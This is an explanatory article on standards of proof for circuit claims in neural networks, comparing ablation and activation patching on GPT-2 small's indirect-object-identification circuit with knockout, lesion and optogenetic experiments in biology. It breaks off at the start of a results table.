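# Necessity, sufficiency and rescue as standards of proof for neural network circuits

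## What is a circuit claim, and which experiments test it?

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. A circuit claim is the causal claim that these parts produce the behaviour and that the rest of the network adds little to it. Such claims belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network by working out the computation inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit more formally as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which nodes are components or learned features and edges mark where information passes between them.

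Researchers test a circuit claim by intervening on the network. To test whether the components are necessary, they remove them and check whether the behaviour fails. To test whether the components are sufficient, they activate them, or run them without the rest of the network, and check whether the behaviour appears. They can also put a removed component back and check whether the lost behaviour returns, which biologists call a rescue. Geneticists and neuroscientists used all three tests long before anyone applied them to language models. "Necessary" and "sufficient" have a weaker meaning in these experiments than in logic, because they describe what happened under the conditions tested, and results may differ under other conditions.

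### How a transformer produces an answer

Most circuit claims concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that might come next. Each position in the row has its own vector (a list of numbers), which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the row. This vector, as it passes up through the layers, is the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its output back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after each layer is

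stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

so the final stream is the starting vector plus the sum of everything the components have written. A component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then copies in a transformed, weighted mixture of their vectors. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The weights depend on how well a query vector at the receiving position matches a key vector at each of those positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately, passing its vector through a layer of artificial neurons. So only attention heads can carry the fact that a name occurred earlier in a sentence to the position where the model has to answer.

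At the last position, the model converts the final stream into one number per token, called the logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. The logit difference is one candidate answer's logit minus another's, and it equals the log-odds between the two (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). A difference of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a difference of 3.56 means the odds are about 35 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to most others because raising both logits equally does not change it. They also caution that an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like an improvement.

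### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit claim comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should output "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

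Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The right name received only 49% of the probability on average, because many other words could also come next. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why the model gets some prompts wrong.

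Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Their main tool, path patching, changes what one head sends to one chosen target while holding the other heads at their original values. They first looked for heads that directly influence the logits, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on down to the early layers. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

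| Group | Heads | Proposed role on the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so signal the repetition by another route |
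| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up that signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when researchers remove the Name Movers |

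### Ablation, patching, noising and denoising

An activation is a component's output on a particular input. Ablation replaces it with a value that carries no information about the prompt. Wang and colleagues used an average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The head's output then still reflects the grammar of the sentence, but no longer which names occur in it or whether one repeats. Other researchers set the output to zero, and the choice of replacement value can change the result.

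Activation patching instead takes the replacement activations from a second run of the model, using a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt, here the sentence in which John gives the drink, calls for the behaviour. The corrupted prompt differs in some chosen respect. For example, if Mary gives the drink, the right answer becomes "John". In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt, overwrites the selected activations with those from the corrupted run, and sees whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites the selected activations with those from the clean run, and sees whether the model answers "Mary".

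Wang and colleagues noised the four S-Inhibition heads together, using prompts in which the two names had swapped roles in this way. The average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now led by nearly as much as "Mary" had before, although the prompt was unchanged.

To compare such results, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put them on a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

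(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The exchanged prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence, so its logit difference, still measured as "Mary" minus "John", should be near −3.55. The noised run then scores (−3.16 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55), or about 0.05. Denoising starts at 0 on the same scale, with the corrupted run. If pasting one clean activation into that run raised the logit difference from −3.55 to a hypothetical 0, the score would be 0.5.

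Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show why noising and denoising are not symmetric. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean output already reflects the information the head copied. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because the word "Peace" is still missing. A denoised component that is "sufficient to restore" a behaviour may therefore rely on everything computed before it in the clean run.

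The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what a patching experiment can find. Suppose a component encodes only that the next word should be a name. Its output is the same whether John or Mary hands over the drink, so swapping its activation between those two prompts changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt to explore what a component tracks, and a wide range of changes to confirm a whole circuit.

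### The biological counterparts

In a gene knockout, a geneticist disables a gene and looks for the trait the organism then lacks. A brain lesion destroys tissue in one area. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* (Swanson, Chin and colleagues, 2022) cites an early example, in which the physician Paul Broca linked speech to part of the left frontal cortex because a patient with damage there had trouble speaking. Overexpression makes cells produce more of a gene's product than normal. Neuroscientists sometimes add a gene from outside for a related purpose, such as the gene for a bacterial sodium channel that makes neurons fire more readily. In optogenetic activation, they give chosen neurons a light-sensitive channel and then use light to switch those neurons on within milliseconds. Activating one cell type in the hypothalamus this way made animals eat.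 A rescue experiment gives the organism a working copy of the missing gene, or a chosen substitute, to see whether the trait returns.

Swanson and colleagues state the usual rule that activating a circuit shows whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and inhibiting it shows whether it is necessary. They add that a circuit may be only sufficient or only necessary when circuits are redundant or depend on one another.

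| Biological experiment | Closest network counterpart | What stays fixed in the organism | What stays fixed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene knockout | Ablation (strictly, training a network without the component) | The other genes, though the organism may develop differently | Under ablation, the prompt and all weights, which training set with the component in place |
| Brain lesion | Ablation in a trained network | The animal's earlier history and, at first, the tissue elsewhere | The prompt, the weights and the outputs of earlier layers |
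| Overexpression | Multiplying a component's output | The other genes | The prompt, the weights and the direction of the output, which changes only in size |
| Optogenetic activation | Denoising | The animal and its surroundings, with the light off for comparison | The corrupted prompt, the weights and the corrupted outputs of earlier layers |
| Rescue | Restoring an ablated component's output, or supplying a substitute | The rest of the genome | The prompt, the weights and any other ablations |

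The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what each component computes. They do not change during any of these experiments, and the researcher can run the identical prompt with and without the intervention, which is tighter control than any animal study allows. But later components read from the altered stream and recompute their outputs, so the effects of an ablation are never confined to the ablated part.

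The match between optogenetics and denoising is the loosest in the table. In optogenetics, the experimenter uses light to impose a chosen pattern of firing, while denoising replays activity that the network itself produced on another prompt. Denoising also resembles a rescue experiment, but the damage is in the prompt and no component is missing. The table leaves out another common network test, ablating everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit can work alone, because it would be very hard to do in a living brain.

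### Effect, membership and role

A researcher who experiments on head 9.9 might conclude that it affects the logit difference, that it belongs to the IOI circuit, or that it moves names. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, but papers often don't distinguish between them.

A component can have a large effect without belonging to the circuit, because membership depends partly on which components the researchers chose to study. When Wang and colleagues ablated the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the logit difference changed sign. Ablating all the later MLP blocks together reduced it to −1.1. Yet their circuit contains no MLP blocks, because they set out to explain the attention heads and left everything else running.

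The effect of ablating a circuit may also not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, automatically extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including IOI, in five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of other components, equal in number and type. But ablating a different task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much. The difference between the two circuits' effects was 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. The model seems to use many of the components in these circuits for nearly everything.

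A head in the circuit can also show no clear effect when tested alone. Zhang and Nanda denoised the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using logit difference as the metric, they detected seven of the thirteen heads in the main groups they examined, including only one of the three Name Movers. Every head they detected was in the published circuit, so the test missed heads but produced no false positives. The Backup Name Movers are even harder to detect because they matter mainly when other heads are missing.

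To support a claim about a component's role, researchers need to know what the component reads and writes. The evidence for the Name Movers is fairly good. On average, they give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name, and the more they attend to a name, the more their output raises its logit. Wang and colleagues also passed the model's early representation of a name through each head's weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. For the Name Movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test does not depend on how the head behaves at the end of an IOI prompt.

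Patching showed that the S-Inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser degree, which name repeats. Wang and colleagues built some prompts that reversed only the position information and others that reversed only the repeated name. Patching in the reversed position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while patching in the reversed name lowered it only to 1.77.

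Other labels have weaker support. The evidence for the Duplicate Token heads comes mostly from which tokens they attend to, and Wang and colleagues write that they skipped further checks for lack of time. One of the three, head 0.10, did not show the expected pattern on random tokens. Attention patterns are also weak evidence of cause. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention patterns led to identical predictions. The eight Backup Name Movers are the heads outside the other groups whose influence passed an arbitrary threshold once the Name Movers were removed. Only four closely resemble Name Movers, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

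An unsigned *Case Study* of the IOI circuit warns that proving a head such as 9.9 belongs to the circuit does not prove that it does the job its label describes. It accepts the label for 9.9 because the structure of the weights supports it independently of the ablations. But "name mover" suggests a more general job than the experiments strictly cover. Wang and colleagues found that most of the Name Movers (regular, backup and negative) also affect next-token prediction in repeated strings of random tokens, which need not contain any names.

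## Where did the biological standard come from, and do biologists still accept it?

Biologists still run these tests and describe the results as necessity and sufficiency, although they have disputed the practice since at least 1978. *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (Nature, 2018) estimates that the phrase appears in about 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience. Some critics mainly want a different phrase. Others doubt the conclusions researchers draw when a gene or neuron passes both tests, and several of their doubts apply equally to transformers.

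### From genes to command neurons

According to *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019), geneticists have used the words "necessary" and "sufficient" for about 70 years. They call a gene necessary for a process if a loss-of-function mutation, which disables the gene, prevents the process. They call it sufficient if a gain-of-function mutation, which makes the gene more active or switches it on somewhere new, makes the process occur in excess or when or where it normally doesn't.

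One of the founding experiments of molecular biology used both gain and loss of function. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, recount how Frederick Griffith injected a mouse in 1928 with a mixture of dead bacteria from a virulent strain and live harmless ones, and recovered live virulent bacteria. Oswald Avery and colleagues later identified DNA as the substance responsible. An extract of the dead bacteria made harmless bacteria virulent, a gain of function, and the effect disappeared when they treated the extract with an enzyme that destroys DNA.

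Neuroscientists adopted the same pair of tests for single nerve cells. In 1964 Wiersma and Ikeda described crayfish neurons that command the movements of the swimmerets, the small paddles under the abdomen. Researchers found more of these "command neurons" in other invertebrates. Stimulating just one could produce a complete and often complex act.

Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss were studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal candidate for a command neuron, with connections to many other cells and to several muscles. But stimulating it never produced behaviour. It only altered activity that other neurons had started. Other groups reported that the matching cell in related animals could evoke behaviour, and some called it a command neuron. Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) later recalled, in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, that they felt people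 were using the term loosely and without regard to what the cell normally does.

Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, therefore proposed a strict definition. A command neuron is one that is "both necessary and sufficient for the initiation of a given behavior". They set out three steps for testing it:

1. Record the neuron while the animal receives a given stimulus and performs a well-specified behaviour, to learn how the neuron normally fires.
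2. Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer produces the response.
3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete response occurs.

The recording in step 1 supplies the firing pattern for step 3. Without it, an experimenter might drive the cell much harder than any natural stimulus does and evoke a movement that the cell does not ordinarily control. Many earlier researchers had called any neuron that evoked a response under stimulation a command neuron. Denoising comes closer to the 1978 standard on this point than most optogenetic experiments do, because the patched activations come from a real run of the model. Multiplying a component's output by some factor does not meet the standard.

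Kupfermann and Weiss also defined a "command system", a group of neurons that passes both tests as a whole although no single member does. Members that produce part of the behaviour when fired in their normal pattern are command elements. Members that produce nothing by themselves, but change what the others produce, are modulatory elements. A circuit claim is much closer to a claim about a command system than to one about a command neuron, since nobody expects a single attention head to perform the IOI task. The S-Inhibition heads somewhat resemble modulatory elements, because they mainly affect where the Name Movers attend.

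The journal printed replies alongside the paper, and most of the argument was about whether such a narrow definition was useful. Twelve years later, Kupfermann and Weiss wrote that their scheme was "not without problems" but that a number of investigators had found it useful.

### How many neurons pass?

Very few neurons meet the strict criteria of being both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. The best candidates come from invertebrate escape circuits, in which one spike in one neuron can trigger an entire escape, as *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (2012) describes. These movements are fast and vary little. But even the fruit fly's giant fibres, which trigger an escape jump, are necessary only for one fast mode of take-off, according to *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila* (2018). The effect of a giant fibre's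 spike also depends on its timing relative to activity in other neurons. The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), a blog post on the dispute, counts three neurons that meet the strict criteria: one each in the lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

Researchers have mostly responded by relaxing the definition. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* (2019) reports that stimulating single cells in one region of a zebrafish larva's brain could set off hunting movements with no prey present, and that destroying these cells with a laser impaired real hunting. The researchers call the population a command system, noting that a single neuron is unlikely to be necessary in a larger nervous system, where others can do the same job. Fly researchers often say "command-like" instead, for a few neurons that are sufficient to drive a behaviour but not necessary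 for it.

### The argument over the phrase

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argued that biologists were misusing formal logic. In logic, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is both necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, so "square" and "polygon with four equal sides and angles" pick out exactly the same shapes. Applied to a gene and a trait, the logical claims would be:

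- necessary: if the trait is present, the gene is present
- sufficient: if the gene is present, the trait is present
- necessary and sufficient: the trait is present if and only if the gene is

The two genetic experiments support something weaker:

- loss of function: in these animals, under these conditions, disabling the gene prevents the trait
- gain of function: in these animals, under these conditions, extra or misplaced activity of the gene produces the trait

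These two results together do not establish "if and only if", because they come from different manipulations and neither implies that the gene's ordinary presence guarantees the trait. Nature's editorial uses the example of the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. A retina cannot develop without *eyeless*, but it also needs other genes and factors, so the gene is not logically sufficient, though biologists still often describe it as necessary and sufficient.

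Yoshihara and Yoshihara believe that this has done harm in two opposite ways. Biologists apply the phrase too loosely to *eyeless*, crediting one gene with what many genes do, and so strictly to command neurons that they dismiss important cells. The Mauthner cell, for example, drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians but fails the strict test. So few cells pass that some researchers came to doubt whether command neurons exist.

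They object mainly to "sufficient", especially in optogenetics. Switching on one neuron may be enough to trigger a behaviour, but many other neurons then have to carry it out. They suggest "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, and words such as "triggers" or "promotes" for optogenetic results. They would prefer researchers to drop the shorthand and state exactly what each experiment can support. Nature's editorial found only one use of "indispensable and inducing" at the time, in their own paper.

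David Anderson, a neuroscientist, and Paul Sternberg, a geneticist, replied that the whole objection treats the phrase as a definition. Geneticists who call a gene necessary and sufficient are not defining the gene, or the process. They are summarising the results of two experiments, each done under its own conditions. These results sort genes into three classes:

| Class of gene | Loss of function | Gain of function | Typical reason |
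|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary, not sufficient | Blocks the process | No effect | The process needs several genes together |
| Sufficient, not necessary | No effect | Causes the process | Another gene can do the same job |
| Necessary and also sufficient | Blocks the process | Causes the process | Nothing replaces the gene, and everything else it needs is already in place |

Network components fall into the same classes. In the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, the head that copies "Nobel" is necessary but not sufficient, while the later neuron is both. A part of the brain may be sufficient without being necessary. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that can be sufficient for retrieving a memory, although a number of studies had argued that retrieval does not require it. Researchers who relied on those studies might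 never have tried activating it.

Anderson and Sternberg also list what geneticists do not mean by these terms. Calling a gene sufficient for a process does not mean that the process occurs wherever the gene is active, or that the DNA alone would do anything in a test tube. Calling it necessary does not mean that no other gene is necessary, or that the process could never occur without it under other conditions. Anderson and Sternberg regard replacing "sufficient" with "inducing" as a choice between two kinds of shorthand.

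The two sides are close on terminology. Both accept that a gain-of-function result depends on the rest of the organism, and both favour stating the conditions, though Anderson and Sternberg think doing so is too cumbersome for an abstract. They disagree about whether the terms mislead readers. Anderson and Sternberg say that, in their experience, people from other fields either understand the usage or ask about it. Interpretability researchers probably have more reason to worry, since many of their readers trained in mathematics or computer science, where "sufficient" usually has its logical meaning.

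### What passing both tests leaves undecided

One problem that a change of vocabulary would not solve arises whenever researchers test a group of parts, and Anderson and Sternberg concede it to their opponents. A geneticist disables and overactivates the same gene, but a neuroscientist usually silences and stimulates a whole population of neurons, and the neurons that matter may differ between the two experiments. For example, if stimulating a population makes a mouse attack and silencing it stops natural attacks, some of the neurons might trigger attacks when stimulated while others are needed for natural attacks. Anderson and Sternberg suggest saying that the neurons are "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". The same problem could arise even with a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in the fruit fly, because activating one might be enough to start feeding while preventing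 it might require silencing both.

The same ambiguity affects neural network circuits. Ablating a set of ten heads might break a behaviour because of one head, and denoising the set might restore it because of another. The set would then pass both tests even though no single head passed both. Researchers can investigate this more easily in a network because they can run both tests on every head, whereas neuroscientists can rarely manipulate single cells outside a few small animals. But testing heads one at a time misses effects that appear only in combination, and a circuit of 26 heads, like the one for IOI, has about 67 million subsets.

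#### Fuel and accelerators

Yoshihara and Yoshihara also argue that a necessary part may have only a trivial role. If an animal loses neurons that control its legs, it may fight less just because it has become less energetic. It would be wrong to conclude that these neurons control aggression.

Anderson and Sternberg agree that this can happen, and describe it with a distinction that geneticists already use. A permissive cause has to be present for a process to occur, but increasing it does not increase the process. An instructive cause also changes the process when its own activity changes. Fuel is permissive for a car, which needs it to move but goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The gearbox is instructive too, although it works in steps. The car will not run if any of the three is removed,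 so the experimenter has to increase or alter something as well as remove it to tell the two kinds of cause apart.

This problem affects any system whose parts depend on shared resources, and there are signs of it in language models. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small, which has a large effect on the IOI task, might be supplying something that nearly every task needs. Li and Subramani also found that ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit. One would expect this result if many of the components were permissive, but it does not prove that they are. Researchers would also have to vary the components' activity and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Even then, they would need further experiments to find out whether a part acts directly or indirectly, as Anderson and Sternberg say of genes.

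#### Why one test cannot stand in for the other

*On Fallacies in Neuroscience* (Bernard, 2020) describes a paper in a high-profile journal in which researchers removed a gene and found that more cells died after a brain injury. They concluded that the gene's protein is "neuroprotective", which implies that it could be a target for preventing cell death. But they had only compared cells with and without the gene, so they had no evidence that adding more of the protein would save any cells.

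Casadevall and colleagues argue that removing a gene and adding one are stronger together as experiments because each has a different weakness. A mutant that has lost a gene may also carry an unnoticed mutation that contributes to the effect. Adding a gene and seeing a new property shows that the addition caused it, but perhaps only in the unusual setting the experiment created. Adding a part to a complex system can also have unexpected effects. Researchers once inserted the gene for an immune signal, IL-4, into a mouse poxvirus to improve the immune response, and instead made the virus more lethal.

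Hidden mutations are much less of a concern in a network, because an ablation leaves the weights unchanged. An unusual setting is still a concern, and both sides of the dispute agree that negative results are still hard to interpret. If removing a part has no effect, another part may have taken over its function or adjusted to its loss. Animals also have days or weeks to recover from surgery, while a network with fixed weights cannot relearn anything between an ablation and its output.

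#### Sufficient under which conditions?

Grace Lindsay argues in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited ...*, an essay in The Transmitter, that sufficiency is always conditional. Neuroscientists have called one part of the brainstem necessary and sufficient for the structure of a mouse's cries, but a mouse cannot cry without vocal cords or lungs. Lindsay grants that this objection may be trivial, but a more serious one concerns the rest of the brain. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit works, and an experimenter who stimulates one area usually does not know what state the later circuits are in. Those circuits may be in a different state in a slightly different experiment, leading to a different conclusion. A large set of conditions is jointly sufficient for the behaviour, and neuroscientists almost never know the whole set.

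Philosophers call each part of such a set an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. *Lost in translation* applies the idea to complex systems in general, using artificial neural networks as an illustration. Name Mover 9.9 could be an example. It cannot produce "Mary" by itself, but it may be a necessary part of a set of components that can, and a different set that includes the Backup Name Movers could also produce it.

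An experiment on fruit flies shows how much a claim of sufficiency can leave out. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Earlier researchers had found small sets of these neurons that seemed to drive whole behaviours alone. In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) used light to stimulate three of these sets, which made flies walk forwards, groom their antennae or walk backwards. They recorded from other descending neurons at the same time and found that many also became active.

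They then cut off the flies' heads and stimulated the parts of the same neurons that run into the nerve cord. Flies can survive for hours without their heads. The neurons could still act on the nerve cord but no longer activate others in the brain. The headless flies still walked backwards, but instead of walking forwards or grooming, they produced only fragments of movement, such as contracting the abdomen or bringing the front legs towards the neck. A wiring diagram of the fly brain helps to explain the difference. The neurons for forward walking connect directly to 32 other descending neurons, those for grooming to 23, and those for backward walking to 14.

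Braun and colleagues then tested nine more sets of neurons, chosen partly by how many connections they had. As predicted, behaviours driven by well-connected neurons disappeared when the flies were decapitated, while simple movements driven by neurons with few or no such connections remained. So the original claim of sufficiency was correct for intact flies, but for some behaviours that sufficiency depended on a large network that nobody had mentioned. These fly neurons depend on cells that come after them, whereas the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example depended on components before it. A denoised head in a transformer may well depend on components both before and after it.

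#### Does control amount to explanation?

The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin goes further than the other critics, arguing in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (2017) that successfully intervening on a behaviour does not explain it. When researchers say that a circuit is sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, they have shown that they can make the cat chase by activating the circuit, but they have not shown everything the cat needs to do so. Likewise, removing a circuit may stop the chase without revealing what the circuit contributes to it. Gomez-Marin proposes calling the results "relative-contingent" necessity and sufficiency, since both depend on the circumstances of the experiment.

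Much of this also applies to networks. A fall in the logit difference shows that the model favors "Mary" less strongly, but not how it computed the answer. Gomez-Marin also points out that most such claims are true only on average, across many trials and animals. Results averaged over thousands of prompts have the same limitation, because a circuit could matter a lot for some prompts and very little for others.

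Another of Gomez-Marin's arguments applies less well to transformers. Gomez-Marin thinks it is a mistake to treat behaviour as the end of a one-way chain that starts with a stimulus, because animals continually act to control what they perceive and to counteract disturbances. But when a transformer computes a single next token, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A loop arises only when the model takes its own output as input, which the IOI task does not involve.

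Anderson and Sternberg defend tests of necessity and sufficiency as a way to separate causes from by-products. Researchers studying the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins that rose and fell with the clock but did not drive it, until Konopka and Benzer discovered the *per* genes. Anderson and Sternberg call the tests "a critical first step, not a solution". Gomez-Marin also accepts the tests, but objects to treating them as the definition of an explanation.

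In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, the philosopher Aliya Rumana gives an example of the steps that can follow. Brain scans had linked a region of the right frontal lobe to people's ability to stop a movement they have begun, but did not explain how a stop signal could overtake a command sent before it. In 2004 Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed, based on anatomy, that the region may send its signal along a shorter pathway, so that it arrives in time. For head 9.9, the comparable evidence is Wang and colleagues' check of what the head's weights do to a name.

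## What does removing a component show?

Kadem and Zheng trace the practice of ablating attention heads to see whether they matter to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues. That study zeroed the outputs of individual heads in BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads, and found that most contributed little. Researchers usually treat the drop in performance as a measure of how necessary the head is.

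A drop in performance shows only that the model did worse on one measure and one set of prompts after someone overwrote some of its activations. To conclude that the behaviour depends on a particular component, researchers also need to know that they overwrote the right activations, that their measure was not already near its floor or ceiling, and that equal damage elsewhere lowers performance less. The absence of a drop is even harder to interpret, as it is in animal experiments.

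### Removing the right thing

It is easy to remove the wrong thing when ablating an attention head, because the heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream through a shared step. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers at each position. The model joins the 12 heads' numbers into a row of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. Each of the 768 resulting numbers can depend on every head, so the code has to zero a head's 64 numbers before the multiplication to ablate that head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examines what happens when the code zeroes 64 numbers after the multiplication instead.

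A made-up layer with two heads shows the difference. Suppose the heads produce one number each, z₁ and z₂, and the projection mixes them like this:

- first output = z₁ + 2z₂
- second output = 3z₁ − z₂

Removing head 1 should leave outputs of 2z₂ and −z₂. The faulty code instead sets the first output to zero and leaves the second at 3z₁ − z₂, so most of head 1's contribution remains and part of head 2's is lost.

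Huang found this error in existing, unaudited code and ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and none of the five heads that looked most important under one version were in the top five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top fives again had no heads in common.

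The faulty version still produces a ranking of heads and measurable drops in performance, so a researcher would not notice the mistake from the results. Huang found it in a single codebase, so the number of published results it affects is unknown. The mistake is easy to rule out with automated tests like Huang's, which check that the code zeroes exactly the requested numbers and that switching the intervention off restores the original output.

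Neuroscientists can rarely be certain that they have silenced exactly the tissue they intended to. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews experiments that silence the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound. A lesion there can also cut nerve fibres that pass through the area or damage the blood supply. Drugs and cooling can spread to neighbouring tissue, and light used to silence neurons may not reach the whole target. One experiment found large deficits in locating sounds only when both the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone, were disabled. Researchers had often attributed deficits of that size to the loss of the primary auditory cortex.

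### Floors and ceilings

Even a correct ablation can seem to do nothing because the score doesn't fall. This can happen when the model already fails at the task (a floor effect), or when it does so well that it can become much less confident and still give the right answer (a ceiling effect).

The main task in Huang's experiment was to continue a repeated sequence of four words, so that after "river stone lamp green. river stone lamp" GPT-2 small should output "green". It got 99.5% of these right. The comparison task was to add two numbers up to 20. The model got 0.0% right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy.

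Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) on copying and −7.44 nats on addition. A log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of about 0.44, which is usually enough to make the right word the model's first choice but leaves plenty of room for a decline.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, provides an example from the IOI task. In OLMoE, a model that uses about a billion parameters at a time, Xu ablated five heads that attend to the subject's name, as S-Inhibition heads do. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But the average logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95, which takes the odds in favour of the right name from about 52 to 1 down to less than 3 to 1. Someone who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that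 these heads do nothing. (Xu's prompts may differ from the original ones in some way that matters to small models. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of them, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests, though OLMoE preferred it on 99.6%.)

In animal experiments, too, the effect of removing tissue depends on the task. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that rats could still run a simple maze after losing as much as half of their cortex, but that losing more than 15% seriously disrupted their performance in a complex one. Slonina and colleagues add that an easy task may let an animal succeed in an unintended way. For example, animals without an auditory cortex do badly at telling rising tones from falling ones when both cover the same frequencies. If the frequencies overlap only partly, the animals can use the first or last frequency alone, and the deficit is mild. Similarly,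 a language model may still answer prompts correctly after a component is removed if a simpler rule also gives the right answers.

### Matched controls

Lashley's rats also show why one lesion is not enough. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reports that injury to the area striata, the visual part of the cortex, abolished the rats' habit of telling bright from dark, and injury to no other part did. Destroying the area striata also abolished their maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of equal size. A researcher who had lesioned only the area striata would have called it necessary for both habits, without learning that the maze habit did not depend on that area in particular.

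Animal researchers also use sham lesions, in which the animal has the surgery but keeps the tissue, to separate the effects of losing tissue from those of the operation. The equivalent in optogenetics is a control for the heat that the light produces. Experiments on networks hardly need a sham, because running code that doesn't change any activation leaves the output unchanged. They still need Lashley's other control, which is to remove the same amount somewhere else.

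Huang used 100 copying prompts to choose heads and another 100 to test them. On the first 100, Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn and picked the five with the largest average effects. Separate test prompts were necessary because the largest of so many noisy measurements are likely to be overestimates. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen five but excluding those five.

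| Five heads | Average drop in log-probability per head (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
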